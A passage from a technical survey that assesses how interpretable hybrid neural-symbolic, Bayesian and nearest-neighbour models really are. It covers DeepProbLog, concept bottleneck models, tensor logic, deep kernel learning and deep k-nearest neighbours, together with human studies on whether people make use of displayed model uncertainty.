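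DeepProbLog can learn to read digits from pairs of images labelled only with their sum. Suppose the correct sum is 3, and the network gives the second image a 0.7 probability of being a 2 and a 0.3 probability of being a 1. Raising the probability that the first image is a 1 increases the probability of 3 at a rate of 0.7, while raising the probability that it is a 2 increases it at a rate of only 0.3. Training therefore pushes the network more strongly towards reading the first image as a 1. The logic program passes these rates to the network, and ordinary training methods use them to adjust the network's weights. Manhaeve and colleagues describe the logic program and the network as treating each other as a black box.

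*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the work, compares the system with a plain network that maps the two images directly to one of the 19 possible sums. With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog got 97.20% of sums right and the plain network 93.46%. With 300 pairs, the scores were 67.19% and 23.64%, although DeepProbLog's results varied a lot between runs.

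The explicit program also improves interpretability in two ways. First, people can edit it. Manhaeve and colleagues changed the rules to handle two-digit numbers and reused the digit network without further training, and the new program got 93.36% of sums right. Second, learned quantities can have a definite meaning. In one experiment, they replaced some of the training sums with random numbers and added a parameter for the share of bad labels. When 40% of the labels were random, the learned value was 0.415. A person can tell what that number means because the rules fix what it does. The rules don't fix the meaning of the network's outputs in the same way, and the network can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which the sums come out right although the digits carry unintended meanings.

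### Concept bottlenecks

Writing such a program requires knowing the rule that connects the symbols to the answer. Doctors can often name the features they look for in an x-ray without having an exact rule for combining them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) keep the named symbols but let the model learn how to combine them.

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concepts inside a network, which predicts from these concepts alone. The first stage, *g*, turns an image *x* into a value for each concept. The second stage, *f*, turns those values into an answer, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Koh and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, the model graded arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. In the other, it identified 200 species of bird using 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether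 the wing is red.

Here the concepts do have labels of their own. In what Koh and colleagues call joint training, the model minimises

$$\text{error on the answer} + \lambda \times \text{total error on the concepts}.$$

A large λ keeps each value close to the concept it is named after. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose bottleneck units can represent anything. The two stages can also be trained separately, with the second stage trained on either the first stage's estimates (the "sequential" scheme) or the true concept labels (the "independent" scheme).

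The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On the x-rays, the jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for a standard network trained without the concepts. On the birds, it misidentified 19.9% of photographs, while the standard network misidentified 17.5%.

On these tasks, the bottleneck also did better than a post-hoc explanation of the standard network. Koh and colleagues trained linear probes, simple models that try to recover the concepts from the standard network's internal activity. On the birds, the probes got about 9% of the concepts wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. A probe also gives no clear way to change one concept inside the network and see what happens to the answer.

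The design of the second stage determines how much of it a person can understand. In the bird model it is a weighted sum, but with 112 attributes and 200 species it has 22,400 weights. In the x-ray model it is a small neural network with three layers, so a doctor can see the ten concept values and the grade, but not how the network combines the values into the grade.

### Correcting a concept

The doctor can, however, change a value and see whether the prediction changes. Suppose the model reports a bone spur and predicts severe arthritis, but a radiologist sees that the spur is only a flaw in the image. The radiologist corrects the value for bone spurs and runs the second stage again. If the predicted grade falls, the model was relying on the reported spur. This result describes the model and may not hold for the disease. Koh and colleagues point out that swelling can help to predict arthritis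 without causing it, so correcting the value for swelling can improve a prediction even though reducing the swelling would not cure the patient.

In their experiments, correcting just two concepts reduced the typical error on the x-rays from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Correction also improved accuracy substantially on the birds, but only when several groups of attributes were corrected.

The true values came from the dataset's labels, and no radiologist or birdwatcher took part. The test therefore assumed a person who always knows the right answer. The bird labels were especially favourable because Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so supplying the "true" attributes amounts to describing the correct species piece by piece. They call these results optimistic and say that showing a benefit for radiologists would require more careful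 studies with people.

Correcting a model's concept values does not always help. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 on the x-rays, replacing the model's concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error. The second stage had learned to use values that no longer matched their names well. On the same task, they also replaced the three-layer second stage with a weighted sum, which is much easier to read. Accuracy before correction stayed about the same, but corrections became less effective, for reasons they could not explain.

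Recent experiments also find gains, again using dataset labels instead of people. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an experiment that raised the value of every concept labelled as present in an image. The table gives the results on ImageNet and the same bird dataset.

| | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before correction | 81.74% | 76.46% |
| Accuracy after correction | 87.06% | 83.16% |
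| Share of wrong predictions put right | 41.08% | 60.67% |
| Share of right predictions changed | 2.67% | 9.92% |
| Accuracy in a control without matching concepts | 81.08% | 53.54% |

The control suggests that the gain depends on how well the concept names match the values in the model. The fourth row shows that, on the birds, true information about the image changed almost one in ten predictions that had been correct. So a user who corrects a concept can't assume that the new answer is better.

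*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a text caption as the bottleneck. For images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong, adding one concept to each caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points across the datasets. On a set of flower photographs, it rose from 60.6% to 72.8%. The added concept was the top-ranked one for the correct class, so choosing it required knowing the answer. The result therefore shows that the classifier responds to edits in the caption, but not that a person unsure of the answer could use such edits to find it.

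The form of the concept values also affects how much corrections help. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares several designs as corrections accumulate. Models that limit how much information their concept values carry improved steadily with each corrected group. Models with strict yes-or-no concepts started with far lower accuracy and gained little from the first few corrections, although they eventually reached high accuracy. Yes-or-no values are the easiest to read and leave less room for concept leakage, in which a value carries information about the answer beyond the concept it is named for. But a doctor with time to correct only one or two values would gain less from a model that uses them.

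Some designers add a direct connection from the image to the answer because their list of concepts is incomplete. Koh and colleagues warn that this makes corrections unreliable, since the direct connection may carry information about the concept that the user has changed. If the doctor removed the bone spur from the list, the model's answer could still depend on it.

### Rules at use and rules in training

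In DeepProbLog the rules run every time someone uses the model. Rules can also shape a network during training and then disappear. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, do this with almost the same arithmetic. Suppose a network has two yes-or-no outputs with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, and a rule says that exactly one of them must be true. The rule holds if only the first is true, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, or if only the second is, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The total is 0.62, just as for the digits. The semantic loss is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of this total:

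$$L = -\log \sum_{\text{cases that obey the rule}} P(\text{case}).$$

The penalty is about 0.48 when the probability is 0.62, and zero when the outputs are certain to obey the rule. Training multiplies this penalty by some weight and adds it to the usual error. In DeepProbLog, the user receives 0.62 as the answer and can see where it came from. With a semantic loss, the number only affects how the network's weights change, so after training the user has an ordinary network with no rule in it to read.

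The network may not obey the rule either. Xu and colleagues trained a network to find the shortest path across a small grid, with a rule that its output must form a valid path between the two given points. Without the semantic loss, 6.99% of its outputs on new grids were valid paths. With it, 69.89% were. This is a large improvement, but three outputs in ten still broke the rule. (The share of wholly correct paths rose from 5.62% to 28.51%.)

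Such rules can make a network much more accurate without making it easier to understand. When only 100 digits were labelled, adding the rule that each image belongs to exactly one class raised a network's accuracy from 78.46% to 98.38%, because the network could then also learn from unlabelled images.

Garouani and colleagues present their models as interpretable hybrids, but their experiments support this point. They trained a decision tree to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, took rules from it and built them into the first layer of a neural network. One rule says that married people with more than 12 years of education earn above the threshold. The rules raised accuracy from 85.52% to 85.85% with plenty of data, and from 83.62% to 85.07% with less. To examine the trained network, Garouani and colleagues needed a separate post-hoc method, SHAP, which estimates how much each input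 contributed to a prediction. They found that inputs mentioned in the rules had become more influential, but this doesn't establish whether the network follows the rules.

Some systems, such as DomiKnowS, described by Sinha and colleagues, can use rules both as penalties during training and as constraints at prediction, when the system chooses the best combination of network outputs that obeys every rule. When rules are enforced at prediction, a user can rely on them and see which outputs they changed. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, also distinguish encouraging a model to follow rules from enforcing them. They add that keeping the rules explicit lets people inspect how the predicted symbols contributed to each answer, which is no longer possible once the rules have been absorbed into training.

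### One operation for rules and networks

All of these systems have a boundary between the network and the rules. In *Tensor Logic*, Domingos (2025) proposes removing this boundary by writing both in the same form. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as a list, a table or a stack of tables. Domingos observes that a logical rule is the same thing as a common operation on tensors.

His example is a rule about aunts: *x* is an aunt of *z* if *x* is a sister of some *y* who is a parent of *z*. Put the sisters in a table *S*, where *S*ₓᵧ is 1 if *x* is a sister of *y* and 0 otherwise. Do the same for parents in a table *P*. The table of aunts is then

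$$A_{xz} = H\Big(\sum_y S_{xy}P_{yz}\Big),$$

where *H* turns any positive number into 1 and leaves 0 as it is. If Ann is Bea's sister and Bea is Dan's mother, the term for Bea is 1 × 1 and Ann comes out as Dan's aunt. For everyone else in the position of *y*, at least one of the two numbers is 0. The function *H* is there because more than one *y* can link the same pair of people, which would make the sum greater than 1.

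A layer of a neural network also performs the operation inside the brackets, multiplying its weights by its inputs and adding over a shared index, but its tables contain arbitrary numbers instead of 0s and 1s. Domingos shows how to write kernel machines, Bayesian networks and transformers (the networks behind large language models) in this notation, with a transformer taking about a dozen equations.

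Shared notation alone doesn't make a model readable. The table of sisters is easy to read because each row and column has a person's name and each entry states a fact. Writing a transformer as a short equation doesn't make its weights easier to understand.

Domingos makes a more specific claim about the transparency of reasoning with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an object, and in the simplest version the numbers are random. Adding up the embeddings of the objects in a set gives a single list that represents the set. To check whether an object belongs to the set, one multiplies its embedding by that list, entry by entry, and adds the results. The total is close to 1 for members and close to 0 for everything else, with a typical error of √(*N*/*D*) for *N* objects and embeddings of length *D*. For 100 objects and a length of 10,000, the error is about 0.1, so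 a cut-off at one half almost always gives the right answer. With a length of 1,000, the error is about 0.32 and mistakes become fairly common. Relations and rules can take the same form, and a program can then apply the rules directly to the embeddings.

When the embeddings are learned, similar objects have similar embeddings, so a fact about one object lends some support to the same fact about similar objects. A temperature setting controls how much. At zero, each object counts as similar only to itself, and the system makes only strict logical deductions. It reasons more by analogy as the temperature rises. Domingos argues that this reasoning is highly transparent because people can extract the intermediate conclusions at any point, and that at sufficiently low temperatures it is immune to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements.

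Being able to extract intermediate conclusions is an advantage over an ordinary network, as long as they are about named relations. But the argument is strongest at zero temperature, where the system amounts to an ordinary logic program and doesn't use learned similarity. At higher temperatures, a reader could see that a conclusion about one drug came partly from facts about another, but the similarity between the two would depend on hundreds of unnamed numbers. Tensor logic can also learn new relations, which have no names. Domingos reports no experiments on whether people can follow any of this.

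Shah and Zadrozny (2026), in *Implementing Tensor Logic*, tested whether the method computes correctly. Their first experiment used 1,727 parent-child links among 1,972 people in the Bible. They applied the rule for ancestors as a product of tables, which produced 33,945 ancestor links after 74 rounds. The result passed three logical checks, including one that nobody was their own ancestor. This experiment used only 0s and 1s, so it involved no learning.

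In the second experiment, the system learned embeddings from facts about which capital belongs to which country and which country lies in which region. Nothing in the training data linked capitals directly to continents. By combining the two learned relations, the system named the right continent for all seven capitals in the reported test. The third experiment used FB15k-237, a collection of facts about 14,541 people, places and other things. Shah and Zadrozny removed some direct facts and tested whether the system could recover them through two-step chains. Its first answer was right 24% of the time, and the right answer was among its top ten 52.2% of the time.

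These results support the mathematics, but they also show that exact logical results from tables of 0s and 1s do not carry over to learned embeddings, where most first answers were wrong. Shah and Zadrozny state that explicit matrices are more interpretable than black-box networks, but they did not test this. In their third experiment, each relation has a name, such as a person's nationality, and is represented by a 256 by 256 matrix. A reader would learn very little from the matrix's 65,536 entries.

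### When is such a model interpretable by design?

Marra and colleagues hold that a model combining neural networks with symbols can typically be regarded as interpretable by design if the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is bounded and the symbols have the same meanings in the network and the symbolic part. People can then trace which symbols produced a prediction and how, and use the trace to correct errors. Marra and colleagues add that such a trace is faithful to the symbolic computation but doesn't explain how the network arrived at its symbols.

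Adding two single digits easily meets the first condition, since no sum can come from more than ten pairs of digits. The condition is less clear for larger problems, because Marra and colleagues give no figure for the bound. A limit that suits a computer may be far too high for a person. In the comparison by Sinha and colleagues, DeepProbLog needed about 6 milliseconds per training example for digit sums and 755 for deciding whether a picture showed a red shape above a blue circle. A computer can manage both, but a person who easily follows the second rule in words would struggle with the calculation over every pair of objects in the picture. The 22,400 weights in the bird model are also a bounded number. If the condition is to support a claim about interpretability, the bound has to reflect what the intended reader can follow in the time they have.

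The second condition is hard to meet through design alone. A designer can decide how many rules a model has, but what its symbols mean also depends on the training data. Concept labels help, which gives concept bottlenecks an advantage over systems that learn only from final answers, but the labels are expensive to collect. Koh and colleagues estimate how well the meanings match by measuring how accurately a model predicts its concepts on images held back from training. They note that if these images contain the same misleading patterns as the training images, a model can score well on a concept by detecting something else.

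## Neural networks joined to Bayesian models

When DeepProbLog gives an image a 0.8 probability of showing the digit 1, that number comes from a network with one fixed set of weights. The program does not represent uncertainty about the network itself. Researchers join networks to Bayesian models partly to represent this uncertainty, and partly to give a network a structure of named causes, such as a disease that produces symptoms.

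An uncertainty estimate can help a doctor decide when to distrust a prediction, but it doesn't explain the prediction. A model may give pneumonia a 70% probability because of a shadow on the lung or because of a hospital's stamp in the corner of the x-ray, and the estimate is the same either way. A structure of named causes could show which it was, as long as the names accurately describe what the model's variables represent.

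### Doubt about weights that have no names

Ordinary training settles on a single value for every weight. A Bayesian neural network has a posterior over the weights instead. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, write the posterior and the prediction as

$$p(\mathbf{w}\mid D) \propto p(D\mid \mathbf{w})\,p(\mathbf{w}), \qquad p(y\mid \mathbf{x}, D) = \int p(y\mid \mathbf{x},\mathbf{w})\,p(\mathbf{w}\mid D)\,d\mathbf{w},$$

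where *D* is the training data and **w** is one complete setting of the weights. A setting gets a high posterior probability if it seemed plausible beforehand and fits the data well. The prediction is an average over all settings, weighted by these probabilities. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a realistic network, so researchers approximate it, often with a sample of settings.

Suppose a sample of networks estimates the probability of pneumonia from each of two x-rays. For the first x-ray, every network outputs 0.5. For the second, half the networks output 0.99 and half output 0.01. The average is 0.5 both times, but the first x-ray is ambiguous in itself, while the networks disagree about the second because the training data was insufficient for classifying it. More training data could resolve that disagreement but would not make the first x-ray any clearer.

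Researchers separate these cases with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit for both x-rays. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks leaves 0 bits for the ambiguous image and about 0.92 bits for the disputed one. A user who sees only the averaged probability can't tell the two apart. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) also warns that averaging can dilute the uncertainty in the individual networks.

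Neither number shows why the network made its prediction. In the pneumonia calculation, a reader could see how much the one sign mattered. A Bayesian neural network has a posterior over thousands or millions of unnamed weights, so it has even more unreadable parts than an ordinary network. Its uncertainty estimate can also be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes an experiment with a common approximation, which switches off random units and repeats the prediction many times. The approximation reflected the uncertainty of GoogLeNet, an image network, well, but another network remained overconfident because its predictions barely varied between repetitions.

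Antorán and colleagues try to explain the uncertainty itself. Their method, CLUE, looks for a small change to an input that would make the network confident. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an input into a short code and rebuild it from the code. CLUE searches for the code that minimises

$$\text{network's uncertainty about the rebuilt input} + \text{distance from the original input}.$$

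For an ambiguous handwritten digit, the result might be the same digit with its lower half redrawn. Searching among codes keeps the result realistic, whereas changing pixels directly can produce an image that looks like noise but that the network classifies with high confidence. Antorán and colleagues argue that when a network's prediction is uncertain, explaining the uncertainty is more useful than explaining the prediction, which may depend on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

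They also asked people to predict whether the network would be uncertain about new inputs. People who saw CLUE's explanations were right 82.22% of the time, compared with 61.67% for a random baseline. This kind of test, called forward simulation, is one of the few direct measurements of interpretability for Bayesian hybrids. But the participants predicted the network's uncertainty, not its answers, and the explanations came from a separate post-hoc method.

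### Deep kernel learning

A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model that predicts from stored cases and becomes less certain as a new case becomes less similar to them. Suppose outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 before any data arrive, and the only stored case has an outcome one unit above average, measured without noise. If the kernel gives a new case a similarity of ρ to the stored one, the model predicts ρ units above average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). A similarity of 0.9 gives a prediction of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.44. A similarity of 0.1 gives a prediction of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.99, which is almost what the model would predict with no data.

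Ordinary kernels work poorly on images, because comparing two photographs pixel by pixel says little about whether they show the same thing. Deep kernel learning therefore passes both inputs through a network *g* first:

$$k_{\text{deep}}(x, x') = k\big(g(x), g(x')\big).$$

This makes the model somewhat harder to interpret. A commonly used kernel has one adjustable length for each input, which sets how far two cases can differ on that input before they stop counting as similar. If the inputs are age and blood pressure, a doctor can understand what these lengths mean. In a deep kernel, the lengths apply to the outputs of *g*, which have no names.

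The expected gain is reliable uncertainty, but Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, found that the method can overfit, meaning that it fits the training data too closely and does badly on new data. Training maximises

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\tfrac12\log|K+\sigma^2 I| \;-\; \tfrac12\,\mathbf{y}^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y} \;+\; \text{constant},$$

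where *K* is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training cases, **y** lists their outcomes and σ² is the noise. The first term penalises complexity and the second rewards a good fit. Early work on deep kernels expected the penalty to prevent overfitting. Ober and colleagues prove that once training has found the best overall scale for the kernel, the second term equals −*N*/2 for *N* training cases, whatever the kernel. Further gains must then come from the first term, which improves when cases look alike. An ordinary kernel with a few settings can't exploit this much, but a network with thousands of weights can make almost everything look alike.

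They saw this on a simple problem with one input and 200 data points. The deep kernel treated all points as almost perfectly correlated. Its curve was jagged, very inaccurate outside the training data, and more overfitted than that of a plain network of the same depth. The example with one stored case suggests why this can make the uncertainty estimate too low. If the network raises the similarity of a distant case from 0.1 to 0.99, the standard deviation falls from 0.99 to 0.14, and the Gaussian process loses most of the uncertainty it should have.

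Ober and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate ages from 23,708 photographs of faces, first normally and then together with a Gaussian process. Doubling the number of images in each training step from 100 to 200 made the hybrid more accurate but also more overconfident. Its typical test error improved from 0.38 to 0.34 (on a standardised scale), but its average log-likelihood on test images, which drops sharply when a model is confidently wrong, fell from −4.74 to −10.43. This was still far better than the plain network's score of about −48, so the Gaussian process did help.

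Small training steps protect against overfitting because they add randomness. Another remedy is to use a posterior over the network's weights as well. This removed overfitting on the simple dataset, and on the faces it lowered the test error to 0.16 and raised the log-likelihood to 0.42. It also brings back the many unnamed weights of a Bayesian neural network.

Four researchers who developed deep kernel learning dispute this explanation in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They point out that the best overall scale depends on the data and on the rest of the kernel. If a kernel treats two cases as nearly identical but their outcomes differ, the best scale rises, and so does the complexity penalty. The penalty therefore still pushes the model to fit the data. They add that if the original argument were right, ordinary kernels would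 also learn to treat all cases as alike and would produce nearly straight lines, which they don't.

This is a good objection to the claim that nothing restrains the network, but it doesn't overturn the experimental results, and the reply reports no new experiments. Wilson and colleagues accept that the training objective can reward the wrong model and that results depend on how the model is trained. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) also describes deep kernels that overfit despite appearing to have low complexity. Users therefore can't assume that the reported uncertainty is sound just because a Gaussian process produced it. Neither side tests whether anyone understands the models better.

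### Hidden variables with a designed structure

A graphical model is a diagram of variables and the direct dependencies between them. *Composing graphical models with neural networks for structured representations and fast inference* (2016) describes the structured variational autoencoder, which uses a graphical model for hidden variables and a neural network to turn their values into observations. To produce an image of a handwritten digit, the model might pick one of ten clusters, pick a point within that cluster and pass the point through the network. A second network turns an image into evidence about the hidden variables, and the graphical model combines this evidence.

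The designer defines a variable called "cluster", including how many values it has and what it depends on. The clusters and the coordinates within them have numbers instead of names. Cluster 4 might contain the digit 4 or everything written with a slant, and a person has to look at examples to find out. *Variational Message Passing with Structured Inference Networks* (2018) argues that this structure makes clusters easier to interpret than in a plain variational autoencoder. This is plausible, since ten groups are easier to inspect than one cloud of points, but the argument is based on the model's design.

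*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) reports a direct test in which people adjusted a model's hidden variables to try to reproduce a target. Methods that separate the causes of variation well on artificial data, so that one variable might control only size and another only position, also produced more interpretable models on real data. This supports the idea that the way hidden variables are organised affects how well people understand them, although the tested methods came from research on separating such causes, not from work on graphical models.

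Topic models let us compare neural hybrids with a readable Bayesian model that has no network. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. The designer names the variable "topic", but someone has to read each topic's most probable words to name it. Neural versions add networks, often as variational autoencoders. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) examined 40 papers that claimed neural models produce more coherent topics. None of the papers had tested this systematically with people. Instead, they used computed scores, most often one that is higher when a topic's words appear together more often than chance predicts.

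Hoyle and colleagues then ran such tests. In one, people saw words such as "painting", "painter", "literary", "poems" and "casualties" and had to find the one that didn't belong. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, a neural model had an average computed score of 0.256, against 0.156 for a classical model. But the computed scores favoured one model over another in cases where the human tests showed no winner. In a follow-up, *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022), Hoyle, Goel and colleagues found that neural topic models were less stable than an established classical one and matched human categories less well. On this evidence, adding a network improved the score meant to approximate readers' judgments but made the topics less useful to readers.

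### Programs for drawing characters

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum went much further in naming variables by design. Their Bayesian program learning (2015) represents a handwritten character as a short program for drawing it. The program specifies the number of strokes, the simple pen movements that make up each stroke, and how each stroke attaches to earlier ones, for instance at the end or partway along. Given one image of an unfamiliar character, the system searches for the programs most likely to have produced it. A reader can interpret the result as "two strokes, the second starting halfway along the first". The pen movements, which the system learned from other alphabets, have no names.

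The system made errors 3.3% of the time when finding another example of a new character among 20 candidates, and people made errors 4.5% of the time. Human judges could barely distinguish its drawings from people's. These results show that the system behaves like people on these tasks, but they don't measure whether people can use the programs to predict or check its answers.

The original system had no neural network. Feinman and Lake later built a hybrid in which a program still draws stroke by stroke, but neural networks supply the probabilities of where the next stroke begins and what shape it takes. The strokes remain readable, but the reasons for choosing one stroke over another are now encoded in the networks' unnamed weights.

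Goessmann, Schütte and colleagues (2026), in *A tensor network formalism for neuro-symbolic AI*, express neural networks, logical formulas and probability distributions in one notation. They describe explainability through architecture as a central goal of the field. As with tensor logic, however, the notation alone does not name learned variables.

### Concepts proposed by a language model

A concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts, and a person who writes the list may leave out important ones. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to generate candidate concepts and Bayesian statistics to filter them. Each concept is a question, such as "Does the patient currently have diabetes?", and the prediction comes from a weighted sum of the answers.

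1. Start with a few concepts and remove one of them.
2. Take a random half of the training cases and find the phrases in them that best predict what the remaining concepts miss.
3. Give these phrases to the language model, which proposes a replacement concept and answers the new question for every case.
4. Compare the old and new concepts on the other half of the cases. Accept the new one if it predicts them at least as well. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods, so a concept that makes the held-out outcomes half as probable still has a 50% chance.
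5. Repeat for each concept, usually for five rounds, and keep the sets of concepts visited along the way.

The collected sets approximate a posterior over concepts. In a model that predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital, "history of drug use" appeared in 76% of the sets and "uncontrolled diabetes" in 41%. A doctor can read this posterior and object to it, which is impossible with a posterior over network weights. However, the posterior over concepts only shows which concepts help predict readmission, not which ones cause it.

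Uncertainty about a named concept can also show a person what to check in a single case. Feng and colleagues gave a model for bunting birds a picture of a dog wearing rainbow wings. The language model's output for vibrant feathers was 0.5, with the explanation that the wings had vibrant colours but no feathers. However, the process that produces these outputs is as hard to interpret as in any other neural front end. The final prediction also averages over several sets of concepts, so anyone checking it by hand has to work through each set.

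The method did not reduce accuracy. On bird images, it scored 68.0%, compared with 66.4% for an image network and 65.8% for a bottleneck with human-labelled concepts, although these differences are small relative to their margins of error. To assess interpretability, four clinicians rated how predictive the concepts in the readmission model seemed, on a scale from 1 to 3. The average was 2.5, compared with 2.1 or less for the other methods. The clinicians also noticed concepts that suggested action, such as scheduling follow-up appointments. These ratings are better evidence than the inventors' own inspection, but they don't show that a clinician could predict the model's output or catch its mistakes.

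### Does displayed confidence help people?

If a Bayesian hybrid's main benefit is a reliable estimate of uncertainty, people need to be able to use that estimate. The larger experiments on whether people can use such estimates involved other kinds of model, so they test how uncertainty is displayed more than they test the hybrids.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then decided whether to use the model's. Those who saw its confidence relied on it more when that confidence was above 80%, which is how people should respond. Their final accuracy did not improve. The model was right 75% of the time and the participants 65%, and both struggled with the same cases. When the model was unsure, people had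 no better judgement to fall back on. (In a further test with nine people, post-hoc explanations improved neither reliance nor accuracy.)

A larger experiment did find a gain. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) tested 445 people with predictions from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Showing uncertainty made people slightly more accurate than showing predictions alone, by a margin that only just passed the usual statistical threshold. The uncertainty display was also unusually trustworthy, because the researchers had checked its quality against the true answers, which are not available for a new patient. In a second experiment with 600 people, the form of the display made no significant difference.

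Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that showing a system's confidence did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. This average may hide gains in tasks where people know things the model doesn't, but it is evidence against assuming that displaying uncertainty is enough to improve joint performance.

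More recent studies show that people respond when an AI expresses uncertainty, though not always in helpful ways. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that displaying low confidence reduced trust and agreement and slowed decisions in breast cancer diagnosis. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a skin-cancer study in which expressing uncertainty as frequencies helped people adjust their reliance. Zhang and colleagues had also used frequencies ("N times out of 10"), so the format alone doesn't ensure better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate.

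More detail about uncertainty can even be counterproductive. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on four of them. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some a score for each step of the reasoning, and some highlighting on uncertain words. Highlighting made people agree with the model more, and scores for each step made them check other sources less. No version reliably improved accuracy. Explaining the uncertainty may not help either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who saw such an explanation were as confident in their decisions as people who saw none, with both groups averaging 5.78 out of 7.

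Doctors may also welcome a display of a network's uncertainty for reasons that have little to do with the uncertainty itself. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed a network's outlines of diseased tissue on scans. When they also saw its uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. This is an improvement if the display directed them to the doubtful parts of each outline, but trust scores and review times don't measure whether they caught more mistakes.

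## Neural networks joined to prototypes, nearest neighbours and kernels

A doctor who sees that a model is 70% sure of a diagnosis may still want a reason, and a similar past case is a natural reason to give. Radiologists already compare suspected tumours with typical examples. To find similar cases among images, researchers use a neural network to turn each image into features, as in deep kernel learning, and then compare the features.

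### Neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, take a conventionally trained network and change how it predicts without changing its weights. They look for neighbours in the output of every layer, where Caruana's group had earlier suggested using a single layer.

1. Run every training example through the network and store each layer's output.
2. Run the new input through the network. At each layer, find the *k* training examples with the closest outputs.
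3. For each possible answer *j*, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have some other label. Call this count α(*x*, *j*).
4. Compare the count with the counts for a set *A* of labelled examples kept out of training, each scored on its true label:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{\text{number of examples in } A \text{ with a count of at least } \alpha(x,j)}{\text{number of examples in } A}.$$

5. Predict the answer with the largest *p*. That largest value is the prediction's credibility.

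Suppose a network has four layers and the method finds five neighbours at each. Of these 20 neighbours, 17 are stop signs and 3 are speed limits. The method counts the neighbours that don't match each label, which gives 3 for "stop sign" and 17 for "speed limit". If 400 of 1,000 held-out examples have a count of at least 3, and 10 have a count of at least 17, the method predicts a stop sign with a credibility of 0.40. This means that 40% of the held-out examples agreed with their neighbours no better than this one does, not that the prediction has a 40% chance of being right.

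With 75 neighbours per layer, the hybrid was about as accurate as the plain networks. It scored 99.1% on handwritten digits (against 99.2%), 90.9% on house numbers (against 90.6%) and 93.6% on traffic signs (against 93.4%). Its credibility score was most useful on unfamiliar inputs. When Papernot and McDaniel gave the digit model pictures of letters, the plain network's average confidence was 33% and the hybrid's average credibility was 6%. The advantage is less clear on ordinary test images, where the plain network's confidence matched its accuracy more closely than the hybrid's credibility did, although that confidence was nearly always above 80%.

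The neighbours also helped to find errors in the data. Papernot and McDaniel searched for test images where the hybrid gave high credibility to an answer that contradicted the dataset's label. The images they show had wrong or debatable labels, such as a 5 labelled as a 1. The neighbours at each layer can also help to locate a failure. When someone has altered an image slightly to fool the network, the image's neighbours in the early layers have a wider mix of labels than those of an ordinary image.

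Papernot and McDaniel's main test of interpretability uses a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a well-known image network classifies as basketball. Earlier researchers had presented this as a case of racial bias. Among the ten nearest training images in the predicted class, seven showed Black players and three showed white players, and many showed a ball of similar colour in the air. Cropping out the ball changed the prediction to "racket", and the new neighbours were all white tennis players, mostly dressed in white on green lawns.

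The neighbours suggested that the ball might matter, but they were equally consistent with an effect of skin colour, clothing or arm position. Cropping the image gave much better evidence, because it changed one of these features and altered the prediction. Papernot and McDaniel still say that the result doesn't rule out bias. Similar cases can give a person good hypotheses to test, but they share many properties, and the method doesn't indicate which of those properties made them similar.

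### Parts of images as prototypes

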